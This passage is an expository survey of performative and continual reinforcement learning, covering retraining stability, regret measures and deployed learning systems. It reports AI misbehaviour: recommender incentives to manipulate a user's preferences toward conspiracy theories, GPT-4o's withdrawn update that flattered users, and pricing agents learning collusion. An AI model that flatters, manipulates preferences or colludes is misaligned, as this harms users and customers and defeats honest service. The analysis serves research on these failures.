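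A gentler remedy is to move the policy only part of the way towards the retrained one. If each update moves p halfway to 0.6, the policy goes from 1 to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, and approaches the stable point without any penalty. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a tradeoff between deploying updates too often, which can shift the data so much that learning does not converge, and never deploying them, which gives up on reaching a stable point. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extend the convergence result for penalised retraining to a standard model of tasks with very many states.

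These results assume that the environment responds fully before the next retraining. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) models each new environment as depending on both the previous one and the deployed policy. Suppose traffic on the side road moves only halfway to its new level each day. If the road starts empty and the app sends everyone there, it still gives a reward of 0.5 after one day, so retraining on that day's data would favour a policy that will soon receive almost no reward. One of the paper's methods deploys the same policy several times before retraining, which gives the environment time to respond.

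### Stability without a single stable policy

Sometimes no stable model exists. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a number between 0 and 1, where the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Whatever the model predicts, a different prediction would have been better, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0. Outcomes in real systems can also change abruptly at a cutoff. Schools, for example, often use cutoffs in students' predicted chance of graduating to decide who gets extra help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where students just below such a cutoff became much more likely to graduate.

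Farina and Perdomo replace the single model with a mixture, a set of models from which developers draw one at random for each deployment. A mixture is stable if no fixed model would do better on average on the data that the drawn models produce. They prove that any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, produces a stable mixture, however the data change in response to the deployed models.

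1. In each round, the algorithm deploys a model and receives data that the model has influenced.
2. The no-regret guarantee holds even when each round's data depend on the model just deployed.
3. The total loss over T rounds therefore exceeds that of the best fixed model on the same data by at most the regret.
4. Replacing the observed data with their expected values adds errors that average out to zero. An equal mixture of the T models is therefore stable to within the regret divided by T.

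In the alternating example, retraining on all past data instead of the latest round is a no-regret algorithm. Its predictions approach ½, which is also the optimum, because squared error has curvature. If the navigation app retrains on all past payments, it still sends everyone down the same road in each round, and it chooses the side road in 60% of rounds. The two roads then pay the same on average, but the app earns only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 per round, even less than before.

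A true no-regret algorithm, such as gradient steps of suitably decreasing size, earns at least 0.40 per round in the long run, because always using the main road earns that much. It is not guaranteed to earn 0.49, because regret compares the app with fixed policies in the environments that arose and does not account for how those environments would have responded to a different policy.

Policies also determine which states the agent visits, which raises a further difficulty. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture of deployed policies is globally stable if no other policy would do better on average in the environments the mixture produces. Local stability weights the possible improvement in each state by how often the deployed policies visit that state, so a locally stable mixture can miss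 a large improvement that begins in a state its policies rarely or never reach.

Mandal proves that running a separate expert algorithm in each state, much as Even-Dar and colleagues do for changing rewards, achieves local stability. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, without any assumption about how the environment responds. Global stability is not always possible. In one of Mandal's examples, a policy is exactly locally stable, but every mixture has a global gap above a fixed amount.

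If the transition probabilities can vary only within a range of size ε_P, a similar algorithm reduces the global gap to the order of γε_P/(1−γ)³. No algorithm that learns only from its own runs can always get below the order of γε_P/(1−γ). Both expressions are zero when γ = 0, since transitions then don't affect the value. But the first is 10,000 times the second when γ = 0.99, so it is unclear how close to stability a long-horizon agent can get.

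The results for mixtures also assume that the environment responds to the particular policy the developers draw. If drivers respond to the app's average behaviour over a month, drawing a new policy each morning does not produce the separate environments that the proof requires.

### Learning to count the response

In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) aim for the optimum instead of a stable point. Their algorithm estimates how total reward differs between slightly different deployed policies, each in the environment it produces. It then moves the policy in the direction that increases total reward.

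In the navigation example, this can reverse the recommendation. At p = 0.5, the side road gives a reward of 0.5 and the main road 0.4, so ordinary retraining increases use of the side road. But the average reward falls from 0.450 at p = 0.5 to 0.442 at p = 0.52, so a comparison of whole deployments shows that the app should use the side road less. The two methods give opposite recommendations whenever p is between 0.3 and 0.6.

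Chen and Huang prove that their method comes as close as desired to the optimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly and every policy to visit every state often enough. It also requires a bonus for random behaviour that is strong relative to the environment's response, so the method optimises a modified objective, as Mandal and colleagues' penalised version does. In practice, every comparison requires deploying a policy that may be worse and waiting for the environment to respond.

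The response may also come from another learning agent. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulates two firms that set prices with the average-reward version of SAC. Frick uses average reward because prices change often. With a discount factor of 0.99 per half-hour, profits a year away would have a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁷. Within about 50,000 periods, the agents could learn to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that undercut them. In 36% of tests, neither firm could gain from a one-period price change.

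Each policy is then the best reply to the other, but customers pay more. If a period is an hour, 50,000 periods take nearly six years, so the simulation does not show that firms would reach this point quickly. Frick also cites a 2023 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Margins rose by almost a third where nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly where only one station adopted them.

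### When users' preferences respond

In many systems, the reward is a person's reaction, such as a click or a rating, and the policy can change how that person reacts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by giving the person a mental state (including preferences, beliefs and emotions) that can change. Each mental state has its own reward function, so the same event can receive a different reward after the person's mental state changes.

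In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first scores the conspiracy theories at −100, but after seeing them he believes them and scores them at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the system maximises the scores Bob gives at the time. Influencing him for three steps yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system with a horizon of three or more steps will do it. With discounted reward, influencing him scores higher than doing nothing for any γ above 0.5. With average reward, Bob's first objection has no effect.

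Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a single irreversible change of preferences in a deterministic world. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average possible without it, influencing the preferences becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. In another of their examples, clickbait raises the user's immediate reward but destroys trust in later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. The effect of the horizon therefore depends on whether the benefits or the costs of influence come later.

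The designer also has to decide whose judgement counts when Bob's earlier and later selves disagree. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Preferences that score the outcome | What follows |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Influence pays if it makes the person easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Any change counts as a success if the person ends up approving, even with a one-step horizon |
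| Those the person had at the start | Later changes of mind count for nothing, so a Bob who starts as a believer stays one |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help the person to develop better preferences, and may still cause unwanted changes |
| Those at each moment, with a ban on altering their natural course | All influence is ruled out, including teaching and therapy, and often only doing nothing is left |
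| Those at the present step, ignoring all later steps | The system may use clickbait and is less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer must justify the choice, and the system may still move the person away from that set |
| All possible sets, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing | Influence must be acceptable from every viewpoint, so for Bob only doing nothing qualifies |

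Following a person's initial preferences can cause lasting unhappiness, even though it may seem the safest choice. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, even though he scores every step at −10 once he is a poet.

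Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight answers either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious. Several of the answers also depend on what would have happened if the system had done nothing, which is hard to establish for a service that people have used for years.

Retraining on Bob's current reactions does not show developers which outcome to prefer either, because both "never show conspiracy theories" and "always show them" are stable. Under the first policy, Bob does not change, and his reactions favor keeping it. Under the second, he comes to believe the theories, and his reactions then favor continuing to show them.

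### The horizons of deployed systems

Cursor Tab has the shortest possible horizon. According to Behdin and colleagues, it maximises the expected reward of a single suggestion, given the distribution of situations in which users need one. Its policy gradient method needs data from the current model, so the developers redeploy the model every 1.5 to 2 hours. The system handles more than 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million requests per cycle.

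Frequent updates keep the data recent, but they do not lengthen the horizon. The gradient treats the distribution of situations as fixed, even though earlier suggestions affect what code users write next and how carefully they check it. Like the navigation app's gradual updates, the method may approach a stable policy without accounting for how users respond to its changes.

Cursor reports that the trained model shows 21% fewer suggestions and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative and the number of requests is unchanged, accepted suggestions rise by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. The gain is mainly that users see fewer suggestions they don't want. These are the company's own figures, and acceptance does not show whether the code was correct. The figures also do not separate the benefit of constant updating from the benefit of training on users'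 reactions at all.

Lyft's matching program has a longer horizon because it learns the future value of the positions in which its matches leave drivers. Suppose one trip is worth 10 and leaves the driver in a quiet suburb with a future value of 5, while another is worth 8 and ends in a busy district with a future value of 9. The first trip scores higher on a one-step objective, but the second has the higher total, 17 against 15. These future values depend on where the program sends other drivers, so they become outdated as its matching changes.

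Lyft tested the program with switchback experiments, which alternate a whole market between two policies. These experiments are closer to Chen and Huang's comparison of deployments than to ordinary retraining, because each policy's results include the effects of how it redistributes drivers. The periods must be long enough for drivers to spread out under the new policy. Even then, the tests can miss slower responses, such as drivers leaving the platform after several months.

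Lyft reports more than $30 million in additional annual revenue, millions of additional rides a year and shorter pickup times. Behdin and colleagues take these figures from a 2024 paper by Azagirre and colleagues about Lyft's own system. With hundreds of millions of matches a year, $30 million is at most about 15 cents per match, so only a large controlled test could detect the gain. The developers acknowledged that it is difficult to trust an algorithm that can update itself.

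Most providers of large language models, by contrast, train on fixed datasets and release new models every few months, as Behdin and colleagues note. User feedback can still enter these slower updates. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check, and that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

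A rating given right after an answer reflects the user's preferences after the answer has influenced them. Carroll and colleagues had warned in 2024 that standard training on human ratings resembles the objective based on final preferences, and can therefore reward flattery. OpenAI's automated tests and small user trials had looked favourable, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

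OpenAI could reverse the update because it had kept the earlier model and people noticed the problem quickly. Slower effects are harder to trace when a policy changes every two hours, since a test that follows users for a week would span at least 84 updates.

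## Measures for agents that never stop learning

When an agent's policy is replaced every two hours, a score for any single version is of little use to the owner. The owner can instead judge the whole agent, including the rule by which it changes its policy. In some tasks this makes little difference, because the best agent eventually settles on one policy and a score for that policy is enough. To develop a theory of agents that keep learning, researchers have to identify the tasks in which the best agent never settles, and then find a way to score it.

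### Problems in which the best agents never settle

Abel and colleagues define an agent basis as the set of policies among which an agent's learning rule switches. An agent *reaches* the basis if, after some history that can occur, it behaves forever like one member of the basis. An agent that switches among the policies in the basis but never reaches the basis is a continual learning agent relative to that basis. A problem consists of an environment, a measure of performance, a set of available agents and a basis. It is a continual reinforcement learning problem if all the best available agents are continual learning agents.

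The earlier task, in which states A and B look identical to the agent, meets this definition when the basis contains the policies that choose action x with a fixed probability and the measure is average reward. Each of these policies averages at most 0.5, while alternating between x and y averages 1. An agent with any chance of settling on one policy in the basis averages less than 1, so all the best agents keep switching policies.

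If the basis also includes policies that remember the last action, it contains the optimal policy, "do the opposite of last time", and the same task is no longer a continual learning problem. Abel and colleagues prove that some change of basis has this effect whenever at least one available agent is neither optimal nor in the original basis. They argue that the basis is rarely arbitrary in practice, since hardware limits the size of a network and its possible weight settings are the obvious choice. This argument is convincing for a network whose behaviour changes only through its weights, but less so for an agent that also adapts through a memory of recent events, because a designer could count that memory as part of the policy or as part of the learning rule.

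The definition also covers agents that most people would not describe as learning, such as the alternating agent, which ignores its rewards but never stops switching. It excludes an agent that learns well but has a one-in-a-million chance of freezing its policy. Abel and colleagues mention looser versions, such as one that requires an agent only to come close to a member of the basis. They also prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a given agent reaches a given basis.

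The experiment uses a grid world that switches at random among ten MDPs with different walls and rewards. The chance of a switch is 0.1% per step, so each MDP lasts 1,000 steps on average, and the agent cannot see which one is active. Two versions of Q-learning each explore on 15% of steps. One keeps a constant step size of 0.1, and the other gradually reduces its step size to zero. Over 250 runs, the version with the constant step size had the higher average reward.

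With a constant step size of 0.1, an estimate closes 90% of the gap to a new target in 22 updates. If the step size were 1/n at the nth update, an estimate that had already received 10,000 updates would close only 0.2% of the gap in the next 22.

Abel and colleagues call the result unsurprising. It shows that one learner that keeps adapting does better than one that stops, but it doesn't show that the adapting learner is close to the best. An agent with room for ten value tables could learn each MDP separately and use recent rewards to identify which one is active. It would still switch policies forever, so the definition covers it too.

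The definition allows any bounded statistic of future rewards as the performance measure, and Abel and colleagues give average and discounted reward as examples. Whether a problem is continual can depend on this choice. If the agent in the two-state task starts in A and γ = 0, only the first reward counts, and the fixed policy "always x" performs as well as any agent.

Rojas and Lee argue that risk measures that assess the total reward at a fixed date don't suit endless learning, because observations after that date can't affect the assessment and an infinitely distant date would require unlimited memory. They also reject measures that are built to be time-consistent, arguing that new observations could then never change which of two prospects looks riskier. This second argument is weaker, because an agent with a constant discount factor is time-consistent but can still change its estimates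 and choices when it learns something new.

### Average reward under a limit on computation

Kumar and colleagues choose as their objective the highest long-run average reward (in the lim inf form described earlier) that an agent can achieve with a limited amount of computation per step. The limit forces the agent to decide what information to keep, because otherwise it could store its whole history and retrain from scratch after every observation. They leave the form of the limit open because the bottleneck may be arithmetic, memory or communication between processors.

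A limited agent may have to keep learning even in a world that does not change. In one example, an agent predicts electricity prices, which follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. A large network can learn both patterns and then stop learning, but a small network with room for only one must relearn each pattern when its season returns.

This relearning is worthwhile only if it is fast enough. Suppose each season lasts 90 days, and the agent earns 1 on each day when it has the right pattern and 0 otherwise. If it keeps one pattern forever, it averages 0.5 per day. If it relearns in 10 days, it averages 80/90, or about 0.89, but if relearning takes 60 days, it averages 0.33. The small agent should therefore keep learning if relearning takes less than 45 days, and freeze if it takes longer.

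Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on handwritten digits. They made a series of tasks by scrambling the pixels and labels in different ways. Every second task used the same scrambling, and each of the others appeared only once. One agent could store a million past examples for rehearsal and another only 1,000. The agent with the smaller memory forgot the one-off tasks, but its average accuracy was similar to the other agent's because those tasks never returned. The most common measure in this field, performance on past tasks, would have given the agent with the smaller memory a lower score for forgetting them.

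A third agent periodically erased its network and its stored examples. Compared with an otherwise identical agent that never did so, it had lower average accuracy when tasks were short and about the same accuracy when they were long. These experiments used only three random seeds and approximated the infinite average with finite runs.

A limit on memory can also keep regret from vanishing. In another of their examples, an agent predicts the next bit in a sequence and earns a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. At each step the bit flips with a fixed but unknown probability p. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2. An agent with enough memory learns which value is right, and then predicts correctly 90% of the time if p is 0.9 and 80% of the time if p is 0.2, for an average of 85%.

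Kumar and colleagues state that the best an agent with one bit of memory can do is store the latest bit and rely on its initial expectation of p, which here is 0.55. It therefore always predicts a flip and is right 55% of the time on average. However long it runs, it loses 0.3 per step relative to an agent that knows p. Regret against a well-informed agent is thus a poor test of whether a small agent uses its memory well.

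Regret analysis can still cover agents that keep only a limited summary of their history. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) extends it to a single stream of experience without the usual restrictive assumptions about the environment. If the goal is average reward, the discount factor γ can be a design choice, like the agent's step size. An agent can use a low γ while its estimates are poor and raise γ as it gathers data, but its owner still judges it by average reward.

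In the earlier task, the agent can stay with a distraction or travel to a place that gives twice as much reward per step. If the agent already knows the rewards and sets its effective horizon to √t at step t, it sets out after about 21,000 steps when the journey takes 100 steps, and after about 2.1 million when the journey takes 1,000. Both delays are finite, so the agent eventually achieves the highest average reward in both cases. No single fixed γ can guarantee this for every length of journey.

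Average reward is unaffected by any finite delay, so it gives no reason to prefer a fast schedule to a slow one unless the world keeps changing. A rising γ can make the agent's plans inconsistent.

### Scoring an agent in the worlds it creates

Where mistakes are irreversible, average reward can favour agents that were lucky early on. Elelimy and colleagues therefore judge an agent by deviation regret, which compares it with alternatives from the situations it has actually reached.

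These measures are defined on a history process instead of an MDP. A history process is a formal model of the world without resets described earlier, in which the probability of each observation may depend on the agent's latest action and everything that happened before it. The agent may summarise its history in its own state, but that state may omit information relevant to the future.

Each history h defines a new environment, which Elelimy and colleagues call a world. This world consists of everything that could follow h. An agent creates a sequence of worlds by acting. For example, if a matching program spends the morning sending drivers to the airport, it is in a different world at noon than if it had kept them downtown.

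A deviation, φ, is a systematic change to the agent's policies. It might change the action in one state, shift all the network's weights slightly or replace every policy with the same fixed one. The deviation regret after T steps is

ρ_T(φ) = (1/T) Σ_t ( E[Gₜ | φ(σ), hₜ₋₁] − E[Gₜ | σ, hₜ₋₁] )

where t runs from 1 to T and

Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(H−1) Rₜ₊H₋₁

The parts have the following meanings:

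- hₜ₋₁ is the history that the agent has actually produced before step t. Both expectations start from it, so earlier rewards and mistakes cancel out.
- E[Gₜ | φ(σ), hₜ₋₁] is what the agent would expect to earn from there if φ changed every policy that its learning rule σ selected.
- E[Gₜ | σ, hₜ₋₁] is what it expects to earn without the change, including the effects of its own future updates.
- H is the number of steps that count. The discount weights start again from 1 at every t, so a world that arises late in the run counts as much as an early one.
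- The factor 1/T turns the sum into an average over all the worlds the agent has visited.

Positive regret means that the agent would have done better, on average, by deviating. The agent meets the standard if its regret goes to zero for every deviation in a chosen set.

In the task with states A and B, an agent that always chooses x soon gets stuck in B and earns 0. Switching to "always y" would earn 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, so the agent's deviation regret for not switching approaches 1. An agent that always chooses y gets stuck in A and has the same regret for not switching to x. With γ = 0.5 and a long horizon, the alternating agent has an expected return of 2 from every point in its history, while no fixed policy in the basis has an expected return above 1.125 from either state. The measure therefore correctly favours the alternating agent, even though no fixed policy has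 a high average.

### Estimating rewards the agent never received

The agent observes the reward it earned but not the reward it would have earned under a deviation. Elelimy and colleagues estimate this unobserved reward by importance sampling, which gives more weight to stretches of experience that the deviation would have made more likely.

1. For each step t, compute Gₜ from the rewards the agent received over the next H steps.
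2. For each of those steps, divide the probability that the changed policy would have taken the agent's action by the probability that the agent's own policy took it. Multiply the H ratios together to get the weight Wₜ.
3. Average WₜGₜ − Gₜ over all t. (The algorithm as printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.)

This estimator is provably consistent, meaning that it converges to the true deviation regret as the run gets longer. The proof requires the agent to give every action a probability of at least some c > 0 at every step. Without this condition, the deviation might depend on an action that the agent never tries.

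The condition requires the agent to keep exploring forever, which risks a fall when it is beside a cliff. The weights also grow quickly with the horizon H. Suppose a deviation always takes an action to which the agent gives a probability of 0.1. With H = 3, the weight is 1,000 for the one stretch in a thousand where the agent takes that action three times in a row, and 0 for all the others. With H = 10, the weight is ten billion for one stretch in ten billion, and 0 for the rest. The estimate is correct on average, but a deployed system might never produce a stretch with a nonzero weight.

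Elelimy and colleagues also prove that a consistent estimator exists for an infinite horizon when γ is below 1. Their method uses a finite horizon that grows slowly. After T steps, the horizon is about ln T / (4|ln c|), ignoring constants that depend on γ and the size of the rewards. With c = 0.1, reaching a horizon of 13 would take about 10⁵² steps. A faster schedule may work in practice, but the proof does not cover it.

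Their swimming experiment, in which PPO eventually lost the ability to swim, illustrates what the measure adds. A falling average reward shows that something has gone wrong, but not whether the swimmer reached a position from which no policy could do well or the agent failed to use a better policy that it could represent.

To distinguish between these explanations, Elelimy and colleagues used networks saved at different points in each run as the set of deviations. For each agent, they picked the best saved network and sampled the discounted return it would have earned from various points in that agent's history. The saved networks had higher returns, and the agent's own network could have held the same weights. This shows that the failure came from learning, not from a lack of capacity or a position from which no policy could have done better.

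This is good evidence that the agents had a better option, but it does not explain why they stopped swimming. It also provides little support for using the estimator in deployed systems. The consistency proof assumes a finite set of actions, while the swimmer chooses continuous forces for its joints.

### Policy regret and the cost of going back

Policy regret compares the agent's performance with what it would have achieved by following the alternative from the beginning, including how the environment would have responded. In the navigation example, an app that sends 60% of drivers down the side road has a policy regret of 0.09 per round relative to sending 30%, because traffic would have adjusted. Deviation regret also counts the environment's response to a change, but only over H steps and only from histories the agent actually produced.

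Elelimy and colleagues use a two-state MDP to show how far the two measures can differ. In each state the agent can stay or switch to the other. Staying earns a reward of 1 in state 1 and a reward of 2 in state 2, and switching always earns −10. The agent starts in state 2, and the discount factor γ is 1/2.

An agent that never leaves state 2 has a discounted return of 2/(1 − 1/2) = 4. If an exploring agent has moved to state 1, staying there gives a return of 1/(1 − 1/2) = 2. Going back and then staying in state 2 gives −10 + 1/2 × 4 = −8, so the agent should stay in state 1. Its deviation regret for not going back is −8 − 2 = −10, which is negative because going back would be worse. Policy regret still compares the agent with one that never left state 2, so it counts the loss from leaving even though going back would now lower the agent's return.

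This conclusion depends on γ. For a general discount factor, going back is better if

−10 + 2γ/(1−γ) > 1/(1−γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1−γ gives −10 + 10γ + 2γ > 1, which simplifies to γ > 11/12, or about 0.917.

| γ | Stay in state 1 | Go back to state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 28 |

When γ is above 11/12, an agent that stays in state 1 has positive deviation regret, and both measures favour going back. In the shorter version of their proposal, Elelimy and colleagues suggest that one could also set γ to 1 and use H to set how far ahead the agent should look. Staying is then worth H and going back is worth −10 + 2(H − 1), so going back is better once H is above 12. Average reward favours going back in every case, since it ignores the one-time reward of −10.

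No agent can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. Suppose an agent must choose between two unmarked doors that lock behind it, one leading to a reward of 2 per step forever and the other to 1. Whatever rule the agent uses, it has at least a 50% chance of choosing the wrong door under one of the two possible arrangements, so its expected policy regret there is at least 0.5 per step. Elelimy and colleagues similarly note that never leaving state 2 works well in their example but would be a serious mistake in an environment where state 1 gave a higher reward.

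### Does deviation regret excuse too much?

One objection is that an agent may reach a state where nothing it could do makes any difference, and its regret will then be zero. Elelimy and colleagues reply that H can increase during the run, though more slowly than the run's length, so that the agent eventually has a reason to leave. They argue that if no deviation helps even then, the agent is doing as well as it can from the state it has reached.

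The first part of the reply works when γ is 1. In the two-state example, the agent in state 1 then has positive regret for not going back once H passes 12. This part fails when γ is 1/2, because going back is worth at most −8 however large H is. The designer would have to raise γ as well, which changes the preferences the measure was supposed to express. A longer horizon also makes deviation regret much harder to estimate.

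The second part is true but does not help an owner who wants to avoid irreversible mistakes. Once the crowd destroys the delivery robot on the direct route, every deviation earns 0, the same as the robot, so its average deviation regret goes to zero. Its policy regret keeps growing by 4 points per step relative to the safe route. Behdin and colleagues recommend deviation regret as an alternative to average reward partly because production systems can fail irreversibly. Deviation regret is a useful test of how an agent copes after such a failure, but an owner also needs a separate measure or limit for the failure itself.

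Deviation regret does not rank agents either. Each agent's actions affect the situations it later faces, so the agent with lower regret may simply have faced easier ones. Elelimy and colleagues accept this objection and say that leaderboards may still have to use expected discounted return.

They defend deviation regret with an example in which an agent's first action leads either to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, or to endless games of Go against a strong opponent. The agent chooses without knowing this. An agent that happens to choose the easy game will earn more than an excellent learner that happens to choose Go, so total reward mostly reflects one uninformed choice. Total reward can therefore be a bad measure of learning ability, but an owner choosing between two controllers for the same building still needs to know which will perform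 better, including any luck that comes from its default settings. Deviation regret is better suited to checking whether a controller already in use has missed an available improvement.

The remaining objection is that the result depends on γ or H, since the earlier identity that removes γ does not apply here. Elelimy and colleagues assume that the goal satisfies the axioms of Bowling and colleagues, in which γ is part of the preferences. If an owner really discounts at 1/2, staying in state 1 is correct. But if an engineer chose 1/2 to make training stable, an agent that stays there will still score well on the measure, even though it earns half of what it could in the long run.

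### Learning after release or freezing a tested policy

Behdin and colleagues apply these ideas to measurable deployment, which they define as a setting where the agent is too limited to find or represent the best policy but still receives a reliable reward signal after release. They argue that this is always a continual reinforcement learning problem, so the deployed agent should keep learning.

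The argument for continued learning relies on four ways in which a deployed agent's world changes. The agent's own actions may alter what happens next, outside conditions may shift, the owner may revise the goals, and situations may arise that never occurred in training. In a simulation of a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, a frozen policy failed as friction increased, while an agent that kept learning maintained its performance. The argument also draws on the gains reported for Cursor Tab and Lyft.

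Engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release, list the ways it fails and set bounds on its performance. Learning after release can invalidate all these results, which is an argument for keeping the policy fixed. Behdin and colleagues reply that passing its tests does not make a fixed policy safe, because the world will change after testing. The policy may then fail, or people will have to step in, which has its own risks. They recommend continuous monitoring, fallback policies that can take over if the learner misbehaves, and deliberate changes to the environment during development to see how well the agent adapts.

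This is a good argument against freezing a policy and never checking it again, but a weaker one against freezing a policy, monitoring it and replacing it after new tests. More importantly, although the *best* agents never stop learning, this does not mean that an available learning agent is better than a frozen one. The swimming agents and a small electricity agent that relearns slowly are both counterexamples.

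Whether a learning agent does better than a frozen policy can depend on how quickly its failures are caught. Suppose a frozen policy's weekly loss starts at zero and grows by 1 unit of reward each week, and engineers replace the policy every ten weeks. Its average loss is 4.5 units per week. A learning agent keeps up with the changes but has a 1% chance each week of a failure that loses 500 units because nobody notices for seven days. Its expected loss is 5 units per week, slightly worse than the frozen policy's. If monitoring and a fallback policy limit the failure to one day, the expected loss falls to about 0.7 units per week, and learning is clearly better.

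The argument also depends on having a reward signal that can be trusted. Behdin and colleagues limit their position to such cases, and they give click-through rates and acceptance rates as examples of reliable feedback. These rates are easy to record accurately, but they may still be poor measures of what the owner wants, as Bob's scores for conspiracy theories were.

Engineers can test new policies far more often on some systems than on others. To be 95% confident that a policy fails in fewer than one in 10,000 uses, they need about 30,000 uses without a failure. Cursor Tab receives that many requests in less than ten seconds, so such tests could keep up with its updates if each failure were visible immediately. A delivery robot that makes 100 trips a day would need 300 days, and every change to its policy during that time would weaken the evidence from earlier trips.
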